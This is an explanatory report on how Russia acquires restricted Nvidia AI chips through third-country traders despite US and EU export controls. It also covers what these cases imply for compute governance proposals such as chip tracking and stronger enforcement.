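# How Russia gets AI chips under sanctions, and what that means for compute governance

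## Russia, AI chips and the rules that bar them

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States stopped licensing almost all exports of advanced electronics to Russia. The European Union acted a day later, and other allies did the same. The barred goods include AI chips, the processors used to train and run systems such as ChatGPT. Russia still gets some of them, largely through traders in countries that have not sanctioned it. How many it gets, and at what cost, matters beyond the war because several proposals for governing AI assume that governments can control who holds these chips.

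### What an AI chip does

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. To train one, developers feed it text, measure how far its predictions are from the actual next word, and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over trillions of words. Nearly all of the work is multiplying and adding big tables of numbers. Most of the multiplications do not depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can do many at once and finish far faster than an ordinary processor.

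Analysts usually measure AI computing power by the equivalent number of H100s, the chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022, though newer chips are faster. A single H100 running at its peak of about 989 trillion operations per second would need some 320 years to train a large model using 10^25 operations, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Ten thousand H100s would need about 12 days at that speed, but in practice several weeks, since chips rarely run near their peak.

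Training is also limited by memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, while a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, fills 2,000 gigabytes. That takes 25 chips, before counting the extra data that training produces. The chips must exchange results constantly, so the connections between them matter almost as much as the chips. Nvidia's own link moves 900 gigabytes per second between chips, compared with 128 for the standard connection. Servers hold four or eight H100s, and a fast network connects the servers. A buyer who wants to train a large model needs all of this equipment in one place, with the electricity to run it (up to 700 watts per chip, or 7 megawatts for ten thousand). A few dozen chips are still useful for running a finished model or training a small one.

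### Total processing performance

US export law measures a chip's speed by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. Each step is a multiplication followed by an addition, so the factor of 2 converts steps into single operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies; 16 bits is a common format for training. Manufacturers' data sheets already count the multiplication and the addition separately, so in practice one can skip the factor of 2 and multiply the data-sheet speed by the bit length.

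Nvidia lists the H100's speed at 16 bits as 1,979 trillion operations per second. That figure assumes "sparsity", a feature that lets the chip skip multiplications by zero. Without it, the speed is half that, according to a footnote in an early data sheet, Nvidia (2024). The US measure, total processing performance (TPP), uses the speed without sparsity, about 989 trillion operations per second. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. The result is the same at 8 bits, where the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. Since October 2023, a TPP of 4,800 has been enough on its own to bring a chip under the strictest US controls.

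The same arithmetic lets analysts add up different chips. Nvidia's older A100 does 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, a little under a third of the H100's speed, so a thousand A100s make about 315 "H100-equivalents". The conversion is rough because it ignores memory and the links between chips, and because the name H100 covers several products. The H100 NVL, for example, has a TPP of only about 13,400.

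### Chips as a point of control

Governments can control chips more easily than trained models or published algorithms, which anyone can copy almost for free. Chips are physical objects that a factory can count as they leave, and very few firms can make them. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the advanced ones, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines that print their finest patterns. A government that can influence those firms can influence who gets chips at the first sale, but following a chip through its second or third resale is much harder.

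The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, gave its military reasons for restricting AI chip exports in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule aimed mainly at China. It argued that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems.

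Compute governance covers policies that would steer AI development by monitoring, allocating or restricting computing power ("compute"). Its advocates hope that by tracking large clusters, a government could learn who is able to train frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. It could then require safety tests before the largest training runs, or keep chips from actors it considers dangerous. Some advocates also see chip counts as a way to verify an international agreement on AI, much as inspectors count centrifuges to verify nuclear agreements. Two proposals bear directly on Russia. One is to track chips after sale, through a registry of owners or a technical check on each chip's location. The other is a know-your-customer rule, which would require sellers and cloud providers to establish who a customer is and who owns it.

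### The rules on Russia

Some restrictions predate the full-scale war. The EU has had an arms embargo and limits on certain dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) since July 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, and the United States restricted exports to particular Russian companies. The controls introduced in 2022 apply to the whole country.

BIS's *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022) took effect on 24 February. It requires a licence to send Russia anything in categories 3 to 9 of the US control list, including many goods that had not needed one before. Category 3 is electronics, which brings AI chips under the rule, and category 4 is computers. The requirement also covers re-exports to Russia from other countries and transfers between parties inside Russia. BIS has a policy of refusing applications, but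 it reviews them case by case for a few purposes, such as flight safety and humanitarian need. It named Russia's defence, aerospace and maritime sectors as the main targets.

The same rule extended US law to goods made abroad, which is essential for chips because TSMC makes Nvidia's in Taiwan. Under the "foreign direct product" rule, an item made outside the United States is subject to US controls if it is the direct product of certain American software or technology, or of a factory whose main equipment is such a product. An H100 that TSMC makes from an American design therefore needs a US licence to go to Russia, even if no American firm takes part in the sale. The rule applies only if the exporter knows that the item is going to Russia or into something made there, but US export law treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge. BIS added a stricter version for listed Russian military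 buyers, which covers almost any product. It also exempted countries that had promised similar controls of their own, at first the EU members, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

Russia is also in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* marks Russia in all five D columns, as it does for only a handful of countries. BIS takes the D:5 list from the State Department, which added Russia in March 2021, almost a year before the invasion, according to the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2021). Under the October 2023 rule, BIS presumes it will deny a licence for AI chips going to any D:5 destination, or to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one. A Russian-owned firm in Dubai or Almaty therefore faces the same presumption as a firm in Moscow. The rule also introduced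 licence requirements for AI chips going to countries in groups D:1 and D:4, including Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Armenia, but BIS presumes approval for those destinations.

The US has since loosened the policy for China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review, only for buyers in China and Macau, of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. This includes the H200, the H100's successor. Applications to export to Russia still face a presumption of denial, and an exporter applying to sell to China must list any remote users of the chips who are in Russia or belong to a Russian parent company.

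The European rules start from the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/328* (2022), adopted on 25 February 2022, which amended the 2014 sanctions law to ban exports to Russia of dual-use goods and of technology that might strengthen its defence and security sector. The member states have widened the ban repeatedly. In the 20th sanctions package, of 23 April 2026, they put 60 more entities under tighter technology controls, some of them in China, Hong Kong, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, according to *Russian energy revenues, trade, crypto and military industries targeted in 20th round* by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. They also barred sales of certain machine tools and radios to Kyrgyzstan because the goods were too likely to end up in Russia. On 25 November 2026 they added 15 Russian entities, as The Brussels Times' *Russia's military suppliers face stricter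 EU trade restrictions, one entity delisted* (2026) reported. The weak point is political, because EU sanctions lapse unless the member states renew them by consensus every six or twelve months, depending on the type.

To focus enforcement, the allies drew up a common high priority list in March 2022, which now holds 50 customs codes. BIS's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024) divides them into tiers by their importance to Russian weapons. Tier 1 has four codes, all for integrated circuits, which BIS ranks highest partly because Russia lacks domestic production. Processors fall under one of them, 8542.31. Processing units for computers are in Tier 3 under 8471.50, the natural heading for a complete server. The allies wrote the list with missiles and drones in mind. BIS notes that the 50 codes include goods under 3A090, the control-list entry for AI chips, but they also include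 many other goods. Code 8542.31 covers the controller in a washing machine as well as an H100, so trade figures for that code alone are a poor guide to trade in AI chips.

Since March 2024, the EU has also required exporters of high priority goods, aviation goods and firearms to include a "no re-export to Russia" clause in new contracts with buyers outside the EU and a group of partner countries. Older contracts had until the end of that year. Under the model text in the European Commission's *"No re-export to Russia" clause* (2024), the buyer promises not to resell the goods to Russia, to use "best efforts" to stop later resellers from doing so, and to set up a way of detecting such resales. If the buyer breaches the clause, the seller can end the contract and claim a penalty, whose size the parties choose. The exporter must tell the national authorities about any breach it learns of. Later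 resellers have no contract with the European seller, so the EU relies on the first buyer to pass the obligation down.

### Why Russia is a useful case

Russia can afford chips. Before the invasion, it had the world's 11th-largest economy, with about 2% of global output, according to *A Game of Cat and Mouse* (Wiśniewska, 2025), a study from the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw. But Russia cannot make advanced chips. Russian firms design processors, but none comes close to an H100. Russia therefore has to import advanced chips, and the law has closed the direct routes.

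The indirect routes are open because most countries did not impose sanctions on Russia. In March 2022, 141 countries voted at the United Nations to condemn the invasion, but by Wiśniewska's count only 39 imposed economic restrictions. China, Türkiye, Kazakhstan and the other Central Asian states did not. Their governments did not officially endorse evasion, but they typically acted against it only under Western pressure. On 30 March 2022, Russia legalised "parallel imports", which allowed traders to bring in listed brands without the trademark owner's consent.

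The countries that later imposed sanctions supplied about half of Russia's imports in 2021, the EU alone 32%, and these imports were weighted towards advanced technology. Russia depended on these countries even more for integrated circuits. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, KSE Institute, 2026) shows that Russia got its Tier 1 goods (integrated circuits) mostly from the Netherlands, about $20 million worth a month in 2021. Many were presumably foreign chips passing through Dutch distributors. The flow jumped to $63 million in December 2021, which looks like stockpiling before the invasion. These sums cover every kind of integrated circuit, and AI chips would have been only a part.

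Figures for cloud services are harder to find. *The Kremlin*, from the Indian foreign-policy institute Gateway House, reports that Russian companies used Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure before 2022, but it gives no market shares. When the Western providers pulled back, those customers needed computing power from inside Russia or from other providers abroad, just as it became illegal to sell them the hardware to build it. Domestic language models launched in 2023, such as Sberbank's GigaChat and YandexGPT, added to the demand.

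China is the more familiar example of a country under chip controls, but Russia is a clearer one. China buys far more chips, has a serious chip industry of its own, and can now apply for some chips that Washington used to refuse it. Washington has consistently refused such chips to Russia since February 2022.

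## Four views of what Russian chip imports show

Washington's refusals have not kept Nvidia's products out of Russia. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips* reports that in December 2026 the Finnish broadcaster Yle went through customs data and found that Russian companies had bought more than €100 million worth since the invasion. More than 300 firms delivered them from places including the UAE, Thailand, Serbia and China, and most delivered only once.

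People draw different conclusions from facts like these. Some want governments to track each chip after it is sold. Others think the controls already help but need more investigators and prosecutors. Critics see proof that such controls cannot keep chips out, and some Russia specialists doubt that a lack of chips is what keeps Russia behind in AI. Most of the recent debate is about China, so readers often have to infer what it implies for Russia.

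### Follow the chip after the sale

American law covers resales of an H100 as well as its first export, but in practice almost nobody sees the resales. In a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, *Why Russia Has Been So Resilient to Western Export Controls*, Feldstein and Brauer (2024) noted that American components face far fewer constraints once they have left the United States. Researchers at two American think tanks, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the Center for a New American Security, have argued for building checks into the chips.

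Yle's finding supports their case. Sellers screen customers by checking their history, and a firm that sells to Russia once and then disappears has none. But the chip itself remains the same no matter how many firms it passes through.

The most detailed recent evidence comes from C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that traces illicit trade through public records. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. They bought them from companies without the proper credentials, which bundled the chips into much larger contracts. C4ADS also found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that traders sent to Hong Kong and mainland China through Malaysia, Vietnam and India from 2023 to 2025. It thinks these figures almost certainly understate the trade, because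 they include only chips named in the documents. The remedies it proposes include "meaningful post-sale end-user verification", which means checking who has the chip after the sale as well as before.

Another reading of the same findings is that a well-staffed government agency could presumably find such chips without tracking technology. C4ADS, a nonprofit, did so with procurement records, trade data and company registers.

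The main chip-tracking bill in Congress is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which would require exporters of advanced chips to verify where the chips are. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's own representatives had said otherwise in private. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster remembered their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not answer the magazine's request for comment, so the only source for the claim is Foster's account.

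On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a slate of bills to restrict chip sales to China for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). At a hearing the same day, he named three ways around the controls: smuggling, intermediaries in third countries, and remote access to chips in places like Singapore and Malaysia (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Tracking chips could help with smuggling and resale, but not with remote access, because a rented chip never leaves the country where it is allowed to be. People who argue for tracking therefore usually also argue for making cloud providers check their customers.

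### Enforce the rules that exist

Export controls can hurt a buyer even when most of the goods get through. Suppose, hypothetically, that a Russian company has $100 million to spend on chips that sell for $30,000 elsewhere, enough for about 3,300. If smugglers charge double, it can afford about 1,670. If customs officers then seize one shipment in ten, about 1,500 arrive, fewer than half the number it could have bought legally. The chips also arrive later, and because Nvidia releases a better chip every year or two, the delay leaves the company further behind the newest hardware.

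Economists at the KSE Institute in Kyiv, whose tracker supplied the import figures in the previous section, have long argued for stronger export enforcement, as did the officials who ran it at BIS under President Biden. They accept that Russia gets controlled goods, and they want more investigators, more prosecutions, and more pressure on the banks and trading hubs that handle the deals. On this view, controls should be judged by how much worse off they leave the buyer, since some goods get through every ban.

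There is some evidence that governments have not tried very hard. Feldstein and Brauer reported in March 2024 that BIS analysts were tracking violators mainly with Google searches and Excel spreadsheets, and that the agency admitted it could not keep pace with new shell companies. Pressure can also work. US officials pushed G42, the leading AI company in the UAE, to replace its Chinese hardware suppliers with American ones.

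A more recent episode involves AI chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, briefly resigned in November 2026 over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore chip buyer that the US government is investigating for diverting chips to China. (Megaspeed denies it.) The YouTube channel Gamers Nexus had traced a route that took H100s and H200s to Russia through Chinese shell companies. Its investigation, as RBC-Ukraine summarises it, found that this supply faltered at about the time Huang resigned. Chinese intermediaries ran short and tried to order from an independent American IT company, which refused for fear of prosecution. Deterrence is meant to produce such refusals, but this was only one seller, and Gamers Nexus could not establish from the timing alone why supplies had run low.

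The main objection is that Russia's imports of transistors and microprocessors fell steeply in 2022 but then returned to pre-war levels, as Feldstein and Brauer reported. They concluded that "even improved BIS enforcement would not solve the problem", because the governments of countries such as China, Türkiye and the UAE have their own reasons for letting the trade continue. A supporter of enforcement could reply that trade statistics usually count dollars, so imports would seem to have recovered fully even if Russia paid twice as much for half as many chips. Price data would be needed to tell whether that happened.

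Even the 300 suppliers can be taken as evidence that sanctions work or that they don't. Nearly 80 of them later came under US or EU sanctions, according to a Russian-language report of Yle's findings, Pressorg24's *российские компании приобрели компоненты Nvidia на сумму свыше €100 млн*. If most had already made their only sale, the sanctions came too late to stop those sales. But finding a new middleman for nearly every delivery is an expensive way to buy chips.

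### Controls on a widely traded good cannot hold

Feldstein and Brauer argued that Russia still gets chips less because sanctions are weak than because chips are in everything, supply chains cross dozens of borders, and many governments no longer side automatically with the West. They wrote that these conditions are "not mere loopholes to be closed". They quoted a Russian weapons manufacturer who had "no problems" getting chips and thought it impossible to cut Russia off from the world's electronic components. But their evidence concerns ordinary chips, like those in washing machines, which factories make by the billion and any distributor stocks. H100s are expensive, come from essentially one company, and go mostly into data centres, so export controls could fail for microcontrollers and work somewhat better for H100s.

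Nvidia has made the commercial version of the argument. In a written statement for two House committees on 1 December 2026, Huang warned that restricting American suppliers could give rivals such as Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, a protected home market. He also urged the United States not to repeat the mistake it made with 5G mobile networks by ceding AI infrastructure to China. Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, compared this text with the one Huang gave the Senate two days later and found that the Senate version omitted both warnings. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026) still included the general principle, the first of three, that America does best when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology.

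Nvidia also changed its position on smuggling at the Senate hearing. For years Huang had said he was certain that nobody was diverting the company's chips to China, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgement that smugglers had taken the company's chips into China.

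Nvidia now defends a narrower claim. Huang believes that the company never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them, or would divert them, to China. Because this claim concerns only what Nvidia believed, it would remain true even if investigators proved large-scale smuggling. When Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked about earlier statements that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion, Huang answered, "It was not a lie," as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. Yet Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after inspections of Megaspeed's data centres. Huang told the senators that Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia examine "some of the boxes". So Nvidia had specific grounds to suspect one large customer some eighteen months before the hearing.

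The admission hurts Nvidia's credibility more than it weakens the argument that controls cannot hold. If Nvidia could not establish where the chips were going even with access to a customer's data centres, that is some evidence that sellers cannot police the trade. Huang now says that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He asked for industry and government to work together, and pointed to Fleet Intelligence, an Nvidia tool meant to help locate chips. He did not call for Washington to lift the controls. His position is hard to reconcile with the industry association's doubts about feasibility, and it puts Nvidia closer to the supporters of tracking than it was a month earlier.

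All of this was about China. Yle asked Nvidia how it checks who ultimately receives its products and how it keeps its products out of Russia, but the company did not respond to the interview request, according to Pressorg24.

The commercial argument may apply only partly to Russia. Russia is a small market, so Nvidia loses little by not selling there. The claim that controls push buyers towards China matters more. Feldstein and Brauer wrote that sanctions had pushed Russia towards China, and cited a tenfold rise over pre-invasion levels in exports of American-made chips to Russia through Hong Kong and China. But these were American chips resold by Chinese traders. Huawei gains only if Russians buy its chips instead, and the resale figures do not show that.

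### Chips are not what holds Russia back

Aleksei Kiselev, an economist who writes for Carnegie's Russia and Eurasia centre, thinks Russia was going to miss the AI boom anyway. In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (2026), he blames weak property rights, courts that do not protect entrepreneurs, and a small elite that does not want to be displaced. He recalls Loren Graham, a historian of Russian science at MIT, telling executives and officials at the 2016 St Petersburg economic forum that Russia invents well but fails to commercialise its inventions.

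The dates are the best part of the argument because Graham was speaking six years before the United States barred AI chips from Russia. Russian spending on research and development has barely changed as a share of GDP since 2010. Shares in VK, which runs Russia's largest home-grown social network, lost more than 80% of their value in five years despite state support and little competition. Sberbank's GigaChat sells mainly to the Russian state sector. Kiselev concludes that the emergence of a Russian OpenAI is "nothing but a pipe dream".

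Kiselev's favourite counterexample is Nebius, a cloud company that Arkady Volozh, a founder of the Russian search firm Yandex, set up in the Netherlands. In 2025 it signed a multi-billion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with AI computing power. Kiselev takes this as a sign of what Russian talent can do under better institutions. But moving to the Netherlands gave Volozh both courts that protect his property and the right to buy Nvidia's chips, and the example doesn't show which mattered more. Kiselev does not claim that chips are irrelevant, and he lists Western sanctions, the war and the emigration of specialists among the things that widened the gap.

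People sometimes list electricity among Russia's real problems, though Kiselev does not. It looks like a minor constraint for the country as a whole, since even ten thousand H100s would draw a tiny fraction of the power Russia generates. A company may still struggle to get a grid connection where it wants one.

The same school of thought also covers weapons. Most of the chips in Russian weapons are small, cheap and found everywhere. Feldstein and Brauer give the example of the Orlan-10 reconnaissance drone. Its generator uses a Texas Instruments chip common in heating and air-conditioning systems, and its flight controller contains parts also used in washing machines and weather stations. Where Russia cannot get military-grade chips that tolerate heat, its engineers use ordinary ones and add heat sinks and insulation. No chip registry would list such parts, which Feldstein and Brauer call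 "omni-use" technology because they turn up in every part of the modern economy.

Morales (2026), in *At least 300 companies routed $108 million in Nvidia GPUs to Russia*, reports that chips from Jetson, Nvidia's line of small computers for robots, cameras and drones, have turned up in weapon wreckage. These modules are far weaker than an H100, and rules written for data-centre chips may miss them. But a drone that uses one to recognise targets needs an AI processor, and a chip from a washing machine would not do the job. So even if Kiselev is right about a Russian OpenAI, smaller AI chips could still matter a good deal on the battlefield.

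### Which of the views fit together

Tracking and better enforcement are easy to combine, since investigators would be the main users of tracking data. Supporters of the two approaches disagree about which should come first. If BIS is mainly short of staff, nobody will follow up on the alerts from location checks, but if it is mainly short of information, extra staff will spend their time on shell companies that have already closed.

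Kiselev's view is also compatible with the enforcement view. Controls can make H100s scarce for a Russian company while bad institutions harm it even more. The two views differ on how much of the damage comes from the controls, and settling that completely would require seeing how Russia did with plenty of chips.

The views that Russia can always get chips and that chips were never its problem fit together even more naturally, and Feldstein and Brauer's work supports both. Together, they explain why Russian AI lags despite leaks in the controls. The case for tracking chips fits less easily with Kiselev's argument that Russia could not have done much with H100s. If that is true, a registry might track them perfectly and still change little.

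The main disagreement is about whether the controls are worth having if chips still get through, as both sides agree they do. The two sides differ on how many fewer chips Russia gets because of the controls, what it pays for them, and how much the controls burden everyone else.

### The questions on which they part

Six questions divide these views, and evidence could at least partly answer each of them.

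- How much gets through? Counting chips is only half of it. The useful figure is how many H100-equivalents reach Russia each year, as a share of what its companies would have bought if the trade were legal. A share near 100% would be very bad for the enforcement view.
- At what price? If Russian buyers pay twice what others pay for the same chip, the controls act like a heavy tax. If they pay 10% more, the controls are a nuisance, and the critics are mostly right.
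- Does enforcement deter? After a prosecution, a sanctions listing or a warning to a trading hub, the total flow to Russia might fall and stay down, or it might move to another country within months. Looking only at the country under pressure would give the wrong answer.
- Do substitutes or rented compute fill the gap? Huawei's warning value for Nvidia depends on Russians actually buying Huawei's chips in quantity. If they rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres instead, customer checks by cloud providers matter more than tracking.
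- What does the leaked compute permit? The answer depends on whether the chips sit in one large cluster or in small lots at hundreds of firms. Weapons are a separate matter, because a drone needs one small chip.
- Would tracking have caught these shipments? For each known case, one can ask whether the chip was of a type that the proposed rules cover, whether a location check would have raised an alarm, and whether anyone could still have done something about it by then.

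## How AI chips reach Russia through third countries

Nvidia usually sells H100s to server makers such as Dell rather than to the companies that will use them. The server maker typically puts eight chips in one machine and sells it to a distributor or a data centre. In the Russian cases, the machine later reaches a trader in a country without sanctions. The trader sells it to a Russian trading company, which clears it through customs and passes it on to whoever ordered it.

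Most of what outsiders know about this trade comes from customs records, which commercial firms collect and sell to journalists. Each record lists the exporter, the importer and a description of the goods for one border crossing. The records cover the middle of the supply chain well, but they seldom show who bought a server from its maker or who ended up using it in Russia, and even careful investigators often have to guess at both.

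### Parallel imports

Russia has made it easier to import computer hardware from third countries without the manufacturer's permission. A trademark owner can often block unauthorized imports of its goods, even when they are genuine. In Russia and its partners in the Eurasian Economic Union (Armenia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan), the owner kept that right until it had put the item on sale inside the union. Someone who bought a Dell server in Mumbai and shipped it to Moscow could therefore face a claim from Dell. In March 2022, the Russian government removed that risk for the brands and product types on an official list, which covers many makers of computers and electronics. The owner can no longer block imports of those goods into Russia once it has sold them anywhere in the world.

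The parallel import scheme changes only Russian trademark law, so an H100 server imported under it still lacks the American licence it needs. But the importer breaks no Russian law, and can declare the server, pay the tax on it and resell it with ordinary invoices. Investigators can find restricted servers in customs data largely because the people filling in the Russian forms had little reason to hide them.

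### A drug company in Mumbai

Bloomberg published the largest documented case on 27 October 2024. It concerned Shreya Life Sciences, a Mumbai company that mainly distributed medicines. Using data from the trade-tracking firms ImportGenius and NBD, Bloomberg's reporters found that Shreya had exported 1,111 Dell servers to Russia between April and August 2024 (Bloomberg Law, *An Indian Pharma Firm Is Sending Nvidia Chips to Russia at War*, 2024).

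All 1,111 servers were PowerEdge XE9680s, one of Dell's most advanced models for AI work. The Edge Malaysia, which republished Bloomberg's article, reports that specifications were available for 998 of them, all with H100s (about 8,000 chips, at eight per server). The other 113 could have held either H100s or AMD's competing MI300X, since Dell sells the model with both, according to Tom's Hardware's *Indian firms secretly funneled AMD, Nvidia AI GPUs to Russia*. Two Russian trading companies, Main Chain Ltd and I.S LLC, imported the shipments, which were worth $300 million.

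Shreya, a drug distributor that supplied AI servers to Russia, was founded in Moscow in 1995 and began shipping technology to Russia in September 2022, seven months into the full-scale war, according to Euromaidan Press' *Indian pharma company channels sanctioned AI servers used by military to Russia* (2024). Some of its first technology customers later came under US sanctions. The Decoder's *Indian company ships $300 million worth of AI servers to Russia* links the change of business to a debt to Promsvyazbank, the state bank that serves Russia's defence industry. Shreya therefore had contacts in Russia, and apparently a financial motive, before it began supplying AI servers.

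Asia Business Daily's *India Was a Hole* reports that Main Chain, the Russian company Shreya supplied, also bought technology from Hayers Infotech, another Indian firm.

India has not joined the sanctions. It calls for an end to the fighting but avoids openly condemning Russia and continues to trade with it. Indian law does not require exporters to follow American or European bans, and press accounts of the case agree that the shipments were legal under India's trade rules. But each server also needed a US re-export licence to go from India to Russia, so the shipments broke American law even though Shreya had no office in the United States.

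The United States can punish middlemen even in countries that its sanctions don't bind. On 30 October 2024, three days after Bloomberg's article, it put Shreya on its sanctions list. India's foreign ministry replied that, as it understood the matter, the companies listed that day had not violated Indian law. Shreya did not respond when the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which collects allegations against companies, invited it to comment on the reports. Scott Nover's *Middlemen help US chips into China and Russia* was therefore a little too pessimistic in arguing that, because US sanctions don't bind India, it was unclear what recourse the United States had unless Dell or Nvidia had knowingly sold to middlemen.

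Dell ended its operations in Russia in August 2022, and Nvidia announced its own exit that October. Since then, Nvidia has described its role mainly as acting against distributors once it learns of a problem. In July 2025, after Ukrainian investigators found one of its small Jetson computers in a Russian drone, a spokesperson promised to "cut off their supply" if any Jetson distributor was violating US export controls, according to TechSpot's *At least $108 million in Nvidia hardware has reached Russia* (2026). Nvidia can act on that promise only if it learns of a violation, and reporters with a subscription to trade data were the ones who uncovered the Shreya case.

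How the servers got to India is less clear. Malaysia appears on the shipping papers for at least 834 of them, and Militarnyi's *Indian Pharmaceutical Company Linked to $300M Electronics Shipment to Russia* concludes from this that Malaysia was the real source and Shreya only a go-between. But Dell has assembled computers in Penang, Malaysia, for decades, so the papers may show only where the servers were built, not who sold them. If an Indian company ordered them from Dell or its distributor, there may have been only one intermediate sale between Dell and Shreya, or none. If a Malaysian reseller bought them first, there was at least one more sale, and one more company that should have asked where the servers were going.

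In 2024 a server maker needed no US licence to sell H100s in Malaysia or India. Malaysia was outside the country groups that the October 2023 rule covered, and India was in Country Group A:5, whose members get some of the easiest access to controlled American goods. Dell was legally required to refuse a sale only if it knew, or had strong reason to suspect, that the servers were meant for Russia. An order from a Penang reseller or a Mumbai data-centre company would not have raised that suspicion, but an order for a thousand AI servers from a distributor of medicines should have.

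### Three hundred sellers

Yle's investigation found almost the opposite pattern, with hundreds of sellers, most of them tiny. *Rosja kupiła sprzęt NVIDII za ponad 100 mln euro mimo sankcji* (Petryszyn, 2026) reports that the broadcaster's investigative team, MOT, published the investigation on 5 December 2026. If the €100 million in Nvidia sales were spread evenly over some 300 sellers, each would have sold roughly €330,000 worth, not much more than one of Shreya's servers cost. The actual sums must vary widely, and some of the deliveries may have been graphics cards or small modules, because Yle counted Nvidia products in general.

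Most of the goods were already under EU or US restrictions when the sellers exported them. The Latvian news site nra.lv reports in *"Nvidia" komponenti nonāk Krievijā* (2026) that China stood out among the sellers' countries. TechSpot reports that some of the Russian buyers supply the arms industry directly. Shreya alone moved nearly three times the total value that Yle counted, which suggests that Yle's records miss a good deal of the trade.

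Two of the intermediaries were in Finland. Luminor, a logistics company in Vantaa, sent Nvidia microchips from Finland at least once to Mayak, a St Petersburg company under EU sanctions. Finnish prosecutors have charged Luminor's chief executive, who denies the charges. The papers for a different delivery to Mayak list Finnlife, a company from Pyhtää, as the forwarding agent, usually the firm that arranges transport and handles customs documents. That cargo, which customs data describe as Nvidia computer equipment, left from Türkiye. Finnlife had worked closely with Luminor on trade with Russia, and Mayak was already a customer. Finnlife's owner denies breaking sanctions. He told reporters that customs authorities in EU countries had cleared everything the company carried, and that the goods were not on any sanctions list.

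The owner's defence shows how much customs clearance depends on the description on the form. Officers clear what the papers describe, and "computer equipment" covers both a restricted accelerator and a keyboard. Clearance therefore proves that the papers were in order, not that the goods were legal to send.

Almost three years earlier, Yle had studied customs documents and found more than 20 Finnish companies supplying Russia with goods useful to its war, according to Meduza's *More than 20 Finnish companies reportedly exporting military goods to Russia* (2024). They were small freight and logistics firms whose owners had Russian backgrounds. One had shipped sensors, diesel engines, fuel pumps and transmission parts. Yle did not name the companies at the time, partly because no court had convicted the owners. Nvidia hardware seems to have moved through the same sort of company, which suggests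 that at least some of the sellers were in the business of shipping all kinds of goods to Russia.

It's harder to say why most sellers appear only once. Some were presumably shell companies registered for a single deal and then dropped. Others could have been ordinary electronics dealers who accepted one good offer from a stranger without asking many questions. Others may be the same few people trading under a new name each time, who would appear in customs records as several unrelated firms. These explanations call for different responses, because a warning letter can teach an honest but careless dealer to check buyers but won't stop someone who keeps registering new companies.

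### Servers on offer in Malaysia

WireScreen, an American firm that compiles data on Chinese companies, found several other resellers offering restricted Nvidia chips to Russian buyers in public channels on the messaging service Telegram. Its report *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, published on 24 November 2026, focuses on one of them, Foshan Runli Technology, a southern Chinese company founded in 2017. Runli Tech has run a Russian-language channel since July 2023 and has posted dozens of advertisements for restricted chips since November 2025. It declined to comment.

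On 12 October 2026 the company offered 80 servers built around the B300, one of Nvidia's newest data-centre chips and considerably faster than the H100. It wrote that the servers were in Malaysia and that it planned to ship them through Hong Kong to Russia, or to another country by agreement. A month earlier it had offered a single server with eight B300s, also in Malaysia. On 12 October it also advertised two Lenovo servers, each with eight H200s, which it said it could deliver with customs clearance, tax paid and a full set of documents. The Russian end of such a sale is legal as a parallel import, which makes this last offer less brazen than it sounds.

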